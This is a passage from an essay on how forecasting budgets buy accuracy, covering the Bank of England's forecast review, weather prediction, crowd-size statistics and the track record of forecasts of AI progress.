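The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the past decade. It compares the Bank's published forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and unemployment with those from outside forecasters, two statistical models and a mechanical run of the Bank's main economic model. None of these alternatives would have done better overall. The Bank evaluated its own forecasts, but it also released the code, and Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Learning from forecast errors* so that outsiders can check it.

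The staff also tried to work out what caused the biggest miss. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. Energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine account for about half of the gap, and other global shocks for most of the rest. A bigger economics department probably would not have predicted the invasion. It is less excusable that the Bank's forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022. The Bank has also predicted too much unemployment since 2015. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a faulty model, which a staff with time to study its mistakes might be able to fix.

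### Why the Bank's staff had no time

Bernanke found that the staff had little time. He praised them but called their tools the most serious problem he found. The data software was out of date, so staff sometimes needed extra programs to find a data series or draw a chart. They moved results between models by hand and did not regularly re-estimate or stress-test many of the models.

The cause was the forecast itself, which the staff produce every quarter in a process that takes about six weeks. Meeting the deadline always took priority over repairing the tools. Poor tools then made the next forecast slower to produce, which left even less time to improve them.

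This neglect left COMPASS, the main economic model, with several faults. It assumes that people always expect inflation to return to 2% in the long run, and it tends to predict too quick a return to normal. The staff had stopped using it to estimate the effects of interest rates, a main reason central banks have such models. They and the committee compensated with judgment, adding new adjustments on top of those from earlier rounds. Each forecast also started from the previous one, with small changes. Bernanke warned that this habit could hide a real change in the economy.

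Personnel policy made things worse by giving economists who wanted a raise good reason to leave their subject just as they were becoming useful. Among Bank staff who had been promoted, 45 had applied for a vacancy, 18 had been promoted within their existing role, and 22 had been promoted both ways. Staff in the relevant areas had spent an average of about three years in their current role, whereas senior forecasters at the Fed often have decades of experience in one subject.

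Better software might not have prevented the errors of 2022, since the private forecasters made the same mistakes without using COMPASS. The stronger argument for the repairs is that they would free up staff and let them answer questions they currently can't.

Bernanke made twelve recommendations. They include:

- modernizing the data systems, and giving some staff the dedicated job of maintaining models
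- replacing COMPASS or thoroughly rebuilding it
- tracing large errors to their sources, and discussing them regularly with the rate-setters
- promoting people who stay in one field
- using alternative scenarios in policy discussions and publishing some of them
- dropping the "fan charts" that show a range of probabilities around each forecast.

He advised the Bank to start with the tools, because the other changes depend on them, and said that it would need more money for at least a while.

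By 2026 the Bank of England had done part of this. It had published its first report under the new approach to evaluating errors, improved how COMPASS handles energy, adjusted its estimate of how fast interest rates work, and begun to review the economy's productive capacity more often. The rate-setters were using scenarios in their discussions. The published forecast, previously meant to be the committee's best collective judgment, is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. But the new data systems are unfinished, and COMPASS is still the central model, although the Bank's reply to Bernanke had mentioned a rebuilt COMPASS and an entirely new model as possible replacements.

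Spending on monetary analysis and the committee rose by £11 million in the latest year, and the Bank attributes the growth in its policy costs partly to this program. It plans to invest another £11 million in data, technology and economic modeling in 2026/27. It is also cutting its running costs by 8% that year, and 446 people are leaving across the institution. It is too early to tell whether the reforms have made forecasts more accurate, because the Bank has published only a handful of quarterly forecasts since Bernanke reported, and most of their longer-range predictions can't be checked yet.

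An AI forecasting team could easily make the same mistake. If its funder wants a report every month, the team will write reports and put off checking its old forecasts, because the funder will notice only a missing report. Assigning a few people to maintenance from the start is probably cheaper than repairing everything after ten years.

### What a forecasting staff gives besides accuracy

If free outside forecasts are about as accurate, the Bank's best reason to spend tens of millions of pounds on its own is that rate-setters have to choose between policies. They need conditional forecasts of what each choice would do, such as inflation in two years if rates stay where they are and if they go up by half a point, as well as a forecast of what will happen. Bernanke cites the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who argues that a central bank should make a forecast for each candidate policy and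 pick the policy with the best expected result. Private forecasters have little reason to produce a full set of conditional forecasts for somebody else's decision.

Staff can also use scenarios to find out which unknowns matter. If a different assumption about wages barely changes the inflation forecast, the committee can stop arguing about wages. A large change would justify more research on wages or a more cautious policy. This is close to the regulator's value-of-information calculation for a single unknown.

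Conditional forecasts are hard to score, however. In February 2021 the Bank forecast unemployment on the assumption that the government's program to pay furloughed workers would end on schedule. Most people expected an extension, but the Bank's convention was to assume only announced policy. The government extended the program soon afterward, and unemployment came in much lower than forecast. This appears in the record as a large error, even though the staff may have understood the labor market well. The Bank now tries to separate out such errors by recalculating old forecasts with the correct assumptions.

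Our regulator needs to know whether the probability of a dangerous capability is above the 25% threshold for buying the safeguard, and a scenario of how the capability might arrive doesn't provide that probability, however vivid it is. Coroneo objects to Bernanke's proposal on similar grounds, arguing that scenarios and probabilities complement each other and that the staff's choice of scenarios can leave out the risk that matters. The fan charts may have given poor probabilities, but an AI regulator should respond to that problem by getting better ones.

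Forecasting also helps the committee prepare and explain its decisions, though this benefit is harder to price. Before each big decision, the committee and staff spend weeks arguing about the same numbers, which current and former members told Bernanke was useful preparation. The process shows them where they disagree and gives the committee an explanation to offer the public. Policy may work better if companies and workers understand how the Bank will react to inflation and can plan for it. Bernanke argues that even inaccurate forecasts can make policy more coherent if staff construct them consistently.

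This arrangement avoids much of the uptake problem that ended the classified prediction market. The decision-makers help make the forecast, approve it and have to defend it in public, so they can hardly ignore it. But Bernanke, who sat in on one of the committee's policy meetings, found the numerical link between the forecast and the decision unclear. Members use the forecast to frame their discussion before they decide.

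Britain's economy produces about £3 trillion a year, which suggests that the staff could easily be worth their cost. If better analysis led to interest-rate decisions that raised output by even 0.01%, the gain would be £300 million, more than four times what the Bank spends on monetary analysis and the committee. But nobody has measured such a gain, and the evidence that this part of the job brings benefits comes mainly from interviews with people who take part in it.

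### A day per decade

Weather services have much better evidence than central banks of what their money buys. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, *Nature*, 2015) puts the improvement in weather forecasts at about one day per decade, which means a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Inflation forecasts have not improved nearly as much.

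To make a forecast, a weather service gathers observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. It combines them with its previous forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, including in places where nobody took a measurement. A computer then uses the equations of motion and heat to project that estimate forward in small time steps. The service repeats the calculation dozens of times from slightly different starting points, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is.

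Small errors in the starting estimate grow. Suppose they double every T days, so that an initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days. If a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some level L, its useful horizon is

T × log₂(L / e₀).

Halving the initial error therefore adds T days, whatever the starting point. With a doubling time of two days, extending the horizon by one day requires cutting the initial error by 29%, and each further day requires cutting the remaining error by another 29%. This simple version leaves out improvements to the equations themselves, but it shows that steady progress in days takes ever finer measurement and calculation. Weather services could keep going because computing became enormously cheaper over the same decades, so a buyer can't infer constant effort from a straight line of improvement. Nobody expects to forecast daily weather in detail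 beyond a certain limit, probably around two weeks.

The US National Weather Service costs somewhat over $1 billion a year, and the government pays for weather satellites on top of that. In a 2009 study, Lazo, Morss and Demuth put the total US cost of public and private weather forecasts at $5.1 billion a year. They asked households what the forecasts were worth to them and arrived at $31.5 billion, about six times the cost. People aren't very good at answering such questions, though, and the estimate covers all forecasts together, so a government can't use it to decide whether to spend another $100 million.

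The best evidence linking better forecasts to changed actions, and those actions to smaller losses, comes from *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik, 2024), which compares predicted and actual wind speeds for major US hurricanes since 2005. Governments spent more on protection before a storm when forecasters predicted stronger winds. When the forecast was too low, damage and rebuilding costs were higher afterward.

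Improvements in hurricane forecasts since 2007 reduced the total cost of a hurricane by an estimated 19%, or $5 billion per storm on average. That is more than the federal government spends on all weather forecasting in a year. The estimate accounts for the cost of protection as well as the damage avoided. It is an average over major storms, so the return is much smaller in a quiet year, but few public investments have evidence this good.

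In February 2025 the European weather centre ECMWF began running an AI model in regular service alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures, including the paths of tropical storms, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced a model for tropical storms. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 kilometers closer to the actual position than those of ECMWF's leading physics-based system. That improvement is equivalent to forecasting about a day and a half further ahead with the same accuracy, which would have taken about fifteen years at the earlier rate of progress.

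These models are cheap because others had already paid for the data. Their developers trained them on about forty years of global weather records, which ECMWF had reconstructed by combining old observations with its physics-based model. The models also start each forecast from the public services' estimate of the current weather, so a government that shut down its satellites and bought an AI model would soon have bad forecasts.

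### Why weather money keeps paying

Meteorologists know the laws that govern the atmosphere, and those laws don't change, whereas economists have to use past behavior to estimate how prices respond to wages, and people change their behavior. Coroneo lists such shifts first among the reasons that economic models fail. AI forecasting is closer to economics. Researchers have found that language models get better at predicting text in a fairly regular way as developers add data and computing power, but no comparable rule connects that improvement to a model's ability to break into a computer network. A new training method can also change the trend without warning.

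The next difficulty is getting enough timely data. Weather services use tens of millions of observations a day. The Bank of England waits weeks for the national accounts, which statisticians then revise, so its staff have to estimate the current state of the economy before they can forecast its future. In AI, the leading companies release a few dozen important models a year, and a test loses its value once models can answer nearly all of its questions. Data seems to be the condition that money could improve most. The Bank of England outperformed simple rules by the most when estimating the current quarter, and a government could gain a similar advantage by paying for frequent, standardized tests of existing models.

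Weather services and central banks differ even more in how much feedback they get. A service that issues a three-day forecast every day gets about 3,650 results in ten years for each of thousands of locations. A central bank that forecasts a year ahead every quarter gets fewer than 40, and they overlap, so Coroneo's 20 quarters contain only five separate years. Someone who forecasts AI capabilities three years ahead once a year would have about seven results after a decade, also overlapping. With so few results, a staff can hardly tell a good method from a lucky one. Shorter-range questions bring faster feedback, but skill at them may not carry over to longer-range ones. There is now some evidence on how accurate forecasts about AI have been.

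The last condition is that forecasts don't change the weather. A central bank, though, acts on its inflation forecast and so changes inflation. Suppose that without any action inflation would be 2% + x + u, where the staff can foresee x and nobody can foresee u. The staff forecast that x will be 3 points, the bank raises rates by just enough to remove those 3 points, and inflation comes out at 2% + u. Somebody who always predicts 2% is then exactly as accurate as the staff. A comparison of final errors would therefore show no benefit from the staff's forecast, even though it let the bank prevent 3 points of inflation.

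This may partly explain why the Fed's lead shrank. Inflation became more stable after the early 1980s, perhaps because policy had improved, and a stable series leaves forecasters little to predict. Nobody knows how much of the decline this explains, and central banks would be unwise to treat every failure to beat a simple forecasting rule as a sign of success.

The same thing will happen to AI forecasts that people act on. Suppose forecasters put a 60% chance on a serious incident with a new model, and the company responds by adding safeguards. If no incident follows, the forecasters score worse than if they had said 50%, even though their warning may have prevented the incident. A funder can partly avoid this by asking about things the safeguards don't affect, such as whether the model passes a given hacking test before anyone restricts it. For the incident itself, forecasters should write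 down two probabilities before the company decides, one with the safeguards and one without, although only the one that matches the company's decision can be scored.

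## Finding where more money stops adding accuracy

Private UK forecasters and the Bank of England made such similar errors in forecasting inflation that a buyer who already had one forecast would have gained almost nothing by paying for the other. Errors overlap less in most groups of forecasters, and the amount of overlap largely determines how many forecasts are worth paying for.

### Why extra forecasters stop helping

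Suppose n forecasters each predict a number, such as the length of task an AI system will be able to complete next year. Each forecaster's error has variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², and averaging divides the total by n². The error of the average forecast therefore has variance

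[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

Only the part divided by n shrinks as the crowd grows. The remaining rs² is shared error. The table sets s² to 1.

| Forecasters | Error variance if r = 0.4 | Equivalent independent forecasters if r = 0.4 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
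| No limit | 0.40 | 2.5 | 10 | 1.3 |

The last three columns give the number of forecasters with unrelated errors who would be as accurate as the crowd, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). However many people join, this number never exceeds 1/r, or 2.5 when r is 0.4. This is a simple case of a more general result. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low". The value of consulting more sources can also level off well below the value of perfect information.

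If forecasters all err in the same direction by an average of b, this shared bias adds b² to the average squared error, however many forecasters there are. Only a correction based on their past errors, or a new method, can remove the bias.

At RAND's rate of $200 a month per forecaster, going from 10 forecasters to 50 costs another $96,000 a year and lowers the variance from 0.46 to 0.41. If the funder instead replaced some of the ten with people who use different sources and methods, and the correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the variance would drop to 0.37. With the correlation at 0.4, the variance would stay above 0.4 no matter how many forecasters the funder added.

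Buyers may resist hiring forecasters who use different methods, because such forecasters tend to disagree. In an experiment described in the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, people who saw only consultants' backgrounds preferred groups with mixed backgrounds, but people who saw only the consultants' predictions trusted consultants more when they agreed with each other.

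Letting forecasters see each other's answers can also raise the correlation between their errors and make the crowd less accurate, according to research cited in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014). ACE's teams talked constantly and still did better than people working alone, presumably because discussion improved each person's forecasts enough to outweigh the loss of independence. With ten people, discussion that raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves the crowd's accuracy unchanged if it also cuts each person's error variance by about 16%.

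AI models seem to share much more of their error than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human crowds, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from other work, which would make a large crowd about as accurate as 3 to 10 people with independent errors.

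These correlations may not be comparable, because Spiro measured each error against what happened, counted as 0 or 1. If an event has a 70% chance and happens, everyone who correctly said 70% is 30 points too low. Chance therefore makes forecasters' errors correlate even when their judgments have little in common. But a Brier score includes the same chance error, so the high correlation does limit how much averaging can improve the score. The three models scored 0.161 to 0.183 individually. The published correlations and biases imply that their average would have scored about 0.150, and the average of a very large number of equally similar models about 0.137. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions, but the models worked only from each question's text.

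### What happened as crowds grew

The formula assumes that forecasters are equally good and equally correlated, but in real crowds they are not. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, by Charles Dillon, covers 626 yes-or-no questions with horizons of less than a year. Dillon scored the community forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a 0.012 lower Brier score, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002.

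Popular questions might simply be easier, so Dillon also followed 163 questions as their crowds grew.

| Forecasters so far | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.236 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.179 |

Dillon concluded that accuracy improves slowly after about 10 people, and now trusts a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. Under the formula, each doubling should help half as much as the one before, but in these data the first doubling did almost nothing and the last improved the score by 0.014. Some of the later improvement probably came from news, since forecasters who arrived later knew more. A funder should therefore treat 0.012 per doubling as optimistic. Even at that rate, going from 32 paid forecasters to 64 would cost $77,000 a year and yield about half the improvement that ACE got by replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters.

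### Choosing a few good forecasters

When some people forecast much better than others, adding more people to a crowd can make its forecasts worse. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) studied this in fantasy soccer, an online game in which managers score points when the real athletes they pick do well. Each week a manager names one athlete as captain, who earns double points. The researchers ranked 61,635 managers by their results in earlier seasons, then had groups of them "vote" on a captain for each week of the next season.

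Copying a random manager's captains earned 212 points on average. Picking the most popular captain among all 61,635 managers earned about 280, and so did picking the most popular among 30 managers chosen at random. But the most popular choice in every group of top-ranked managers, up to the top 10,000, earned more than 300. Of those 10,000 managers, 93% scored below 300 with their own choices.

A simple model in the same paper shows why large crowds can do worse. The best manager is right 80% of the time, and each manager further down the ranking has a slightly smaller edge over a coin toss. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 managers. Any managers added after that are nearly guessing, so giving each of them a full vote makes the result less accurate. A large enough crowd does worse than the best manager alone. This can also happen with AI forecasters, since large groups of bots have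 scored worse than ten good ones.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick found a similar pattern in a long-running survey of professional economists, according to the Fuqua School of Business. When they picked economists at random, the average forecast was always more accurate with a larger group. When they ranked the economists by accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten beat the average of the whole panel, and adding more people to the top ten made the average less accurate. The blog Isegoria quotes a report on a forecasting contest in which the average of all 508 entrants beat 84% of individuals, while the average of 12 superforecasters beat 97%.

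However, a Metaculus employee's analysis, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, found that groups of the 5 to 30 highest-rated members never clearly beat the full community. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the small groups did worse on average.

The small groups may have lost because their forecasts went out of date. Somebody in a crowd of hundreds is always updating a forecast, while ten unpaid experts may each forecast once and leave. The ratings reward participation as well as accuracy, so they may not have identified the best forecasters. Metaculus's own algorithm, which includes everyone but gives more weight to people with good records, did better than either group in most comparisons. A funder who already has a crowd should try weighting it this way before dropping any forecasters. A funder starting from nothing can probably do well with 10 to 30 people who have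 good records, as long as they are paid to keep their forecasts current.

Panels that vote yes or no should be smaller still. According to the Santa Fe Institute, research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues suggests that five to seven randomly chosen people are likely to do better than a larger group when choosing between options. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, each person has an 80% chance of being right, but on the other four, which are misleading, each has only a 40% chance. One person is right 64% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 70% of the time. A very large crowd is right only 60% of the time, because it gets every misleading question wrong. If an AI company's safety panel votes on whether a model has crossed a threshold, expanding it from 7 members to 50 could make it less accurate.

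### How much anyone can predict

Some error would remain even with perfect forecasters, because the outcome isn't settled when they forecast it. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) tested how much more accurate large, well-funded betting markets are than very simple methods. For American football, the simple model started with the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and adjusted it for each team's record over its last 16 games.

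| Method | Typical error in predicting the winning margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Betting market | 13.3 |
| Average of contestants in an online prediction contest | 13.4 |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 |
| Home advantage only | 14.5 |

Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, and the market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's. The researchers also polled 100 members of the public, paying each three cents per forecast, or $3 a game in total. The average forecast of those who said they were confident had a Brier score of about 0.22, compared with 0.21 for the markets.

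Baseball markets were barely better than a similar model. For the opening revenues of 97 films, the market beat a model based on the number of cinema screens and web searches by 6%. The market was typically wrong by a factor of 1.9 and the model by a factor of 2.0. Predicting the average revenue for every film was wrong by a factor of almost 7, so the screen and search counts, which are cheap to collect, provided nearly all the accuracy available.

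Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, applies this to AI forecasters in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). He argues that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, and he expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next couple of years.

Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that the market's lead over the simple football model was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Sports leagues also work hard to keep games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can pay players. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the football markets' lead over the same baseline.

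Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. When they looked only at games between a winning team and a losing one, the markets were still only slightly more accurate than the simple model. But even a lopsided football game is fairly uncertain, so this result doesn't show how much a good forecaster could add on a question about war or AI.

Alexander then estimated how far the best possible AI forecasters might exceed the best humans, using a scale on which professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. An AI would score 56 if its lead matched the markets' lead over simple models, 65 if it matched the lead that the elite forecasting team Samotsvety has over ordinary superforecasters, and 85 if it matched computers' lead over human chess champions. For an event that will happen but has a market probability of 50%, these AIs would give average probabilities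 of 54%, 56% and 62%.

He admits that the steps are very rough. He guessed some of the scores on the scale and used AI for some of the arithmetic. He took Samotsvety's score from the group's own promotional record. He rounded the computers' lead in chess up from 2.4 pawns to 3, and nobody knows whether a pawn in chess corresponds to anything in forecasting. His figures are better read as guesses about the next big improvement than as a limit on how predictable the world is.

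Still, they can help show what such a gain would be worth. For a calibrated forecaster, going from 50% to an average of 54% on events that happen lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23, and going to 62% lowers it to 0.19. The effect on a decision depends on how the gain is spread across cases. If the market puts the dangerous capability at 50%, the regulator with the $1 billion safeguard and the 25% threshold buys the safeguard by default. A forecaster who always says 36% or 64% achieves the 4-point gain but never changes the decision, because both forecasts are above the threshold. Another forecaster achieves the same gain by knowing the answer for certain in 8% of years and saying 50% in the rest. In half of those 8%, the capability isn't coming and the regulator can skip the safeguard, which saves an average of $40 million a year across all years.

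Forecasts for AI policy probably have more room to improve than football forecasts, because nobody has spent decades and billions of dollars finding the simple predictors. The first money should go to finding them, since a basic model that uses the right two or three facts may achieve most of the accuracy of a large forecasting program.

### Forecasting further ahead

Forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, but not at a steady rate. The error of ACE's trained teams more than halved between a question's first week and its last. In contrast, the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for 2014–18 were hardly worse three years ahead than one year ahead, because forecasts that far ahead stayed close to the 2% target. Once a forecast is no better than its baseline, paying more people to make it wastes money.

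Forecasts of AI trends can go wrong much faster because the trends compound. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, but forecasters think it doubles every six. Their forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.4 after six months and by a factor of 8 after three years. The forecasters probably all extrapolate from the same published data, so they mostly share this error. If the correlation between their errors rises from 0.4 at short horizons to 0.8 at long ones, going from 10 forecasters to 50 reduces the variance of their average error by 10% at short horizons but only 2% at long ones. Money for a larger crowd is therefore better spent on short-range questions.

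Evidence about forecasts more than a few years ahead is scarce, partly because it takes so long to collect. Rethink Priorities left out questions with horizons of more than a year because an earlier analysis had found Metaculus poorly calibrated on them. Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Borders and the set of nuclear-armed countries both change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast over decades than AI is likely to be.

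A government writing a law that takes effect in three years still has to assume something about conditions at that time. It can pay once for a rough long-range forecast and spend most of the money on questions that resolve within months, whose answers would show early whether the assumption is wrong. This helps only if the law lets officials change the rule if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

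### The halving test

A funder can find out whether extra money still makes a forecasting program more accurate by checking how much accuracy the program would lose with half the money. The funder can test the effect of having fewer forecasters without collecting new forecasts. The funder takes a set of resolved questions, picks half the forecasters at random, recalculates the combined forecast for the same dates, and scores it. Repeating this with a few hundred random halves and averaging the scores keeps the result from depending on which forecasters were picked.

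The same result can be used to estimate the gain from a larger crowd. In the variance formula, halving a crowd of n forecasters increases the error by s²(1 − r)/n, which is exactly the amount that adding unlimited forecasters would remove. So if halving the crowd worsens the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.154, doubling it would improve the score to 0.148, and no number of additional forecasters of the same kind could bring it below about 0.146. This calculation works for simple averages, but only approximately for medians or weighted forecasts.

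Measuring the effect of research time requires an experiment, because people who choose to spend longer on a question differ from those who don't. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* notes that its data can't show whether it is better to have twice as many people or the same people working twice as hard. The funder could test this by randomly splitting the forecasters for each question into two equal groups, one with four hours per person and the other with two. Each person should work under both limits on different questions, and the groups shouldn't see each other's forecasts until the question closes. The funder can then compare how much accuracy is lost by halving the hours and by halving the crowd, and make whichever cut loses less accuracy per dollar saved.

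Comparing scores on the same questions removes most of the effect of question difficulty, but small losses remain hard to detect. If the difference in score between the full and half budgets has a standard deviation of 0.03 across questions, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.003. If the measured loss is also 0.003, the true loss could easily be zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take 900 questions.

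The funder should also count how often the full-budget and half-budget forecasts fall on opposite sides of the decision-maker's threshold. If both forecasts are on the same side of the regulator's 25% threshold on every question the regulator cares about, the extra forecasters have not changed any of the regulator's decisions, even if they improved the score. Halving a crowd of 40 forecasters at RAND's rate saves $48,000 a year.

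The test can undervalue a large crowd because, as Goldstein, McAfee and Suri point out, more people means a better chance that someone has a rare piece of relevant information. One forecaster in forty might know about an unpublished test result that settles an important question, but this would barely change the crowd's average score over a hundred ordinary questions. A simple average of the forecasts would also give that person only a fortieth of the weight, so a funder who cuts the crowd could use some of the savings to pay outsiders for evidence instead of forecasts.

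## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

The halving test needs a large set of resolved questions, and AI forecasting has been slow to produce one. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

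In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on several AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but the best model solved 50%. Later and larger studies have mostly found that forecasters also underestimated progress.

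### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

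| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row in the table counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than always forecasting 50%. This comparison is harsh because the table contains only events that happened. Still, a regulator who acts only when the forecast probability exceeds 25% would have waited if they had relied on either group's average.

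Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' lead on AI may have disappeared in the total because their greater optimism about technology, which made them more accurate on AI, made them less accurate on climate. For example, experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

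Individual participants in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat "no change" but not the trend. Some of the rules' accuracy was luck, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, a funder who paid for the tournament to get better short-range forecasts could have gotten similar accuracy by extending current trends in a spreadsheet.

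The tournament also compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlation was close to zero, so short-range accuracy doesn't settle the dispute over long-range risk.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

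| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
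| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench outcome covers only five of its seven tasks. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high and only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change. A forecast of no change would have been far more accurate on public concern.

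Epoch AI helped analyze the survey and read the explanations some respondents gave. Those whose forecasts were too low on Cybench, a hacking test, often wrote that the tasks looked hard and did not extend the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

Bad data contributed to the revenue error. The survey supplied a figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date, and the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains at most 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of nearly five in one year, which almost nobody expected.

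Respondents also put the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

### A standing panel of experts

Most surveys collect answers only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that answers new questions every month and sometimes repeats old ones. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, panelists give a median and a range, and they write down their reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

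Many of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026, the best score was 94% (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. Respondents to AI Digest's survey, who were less distinguished than the panelists, correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

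Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, exceeded the panel's forecast even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still too low, but this question is a poor basis for judging forecasters because solving four more problems raises the score from 7% to 33%.

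The panel appears to have underestimated progress on METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes with a given success rate. When a survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

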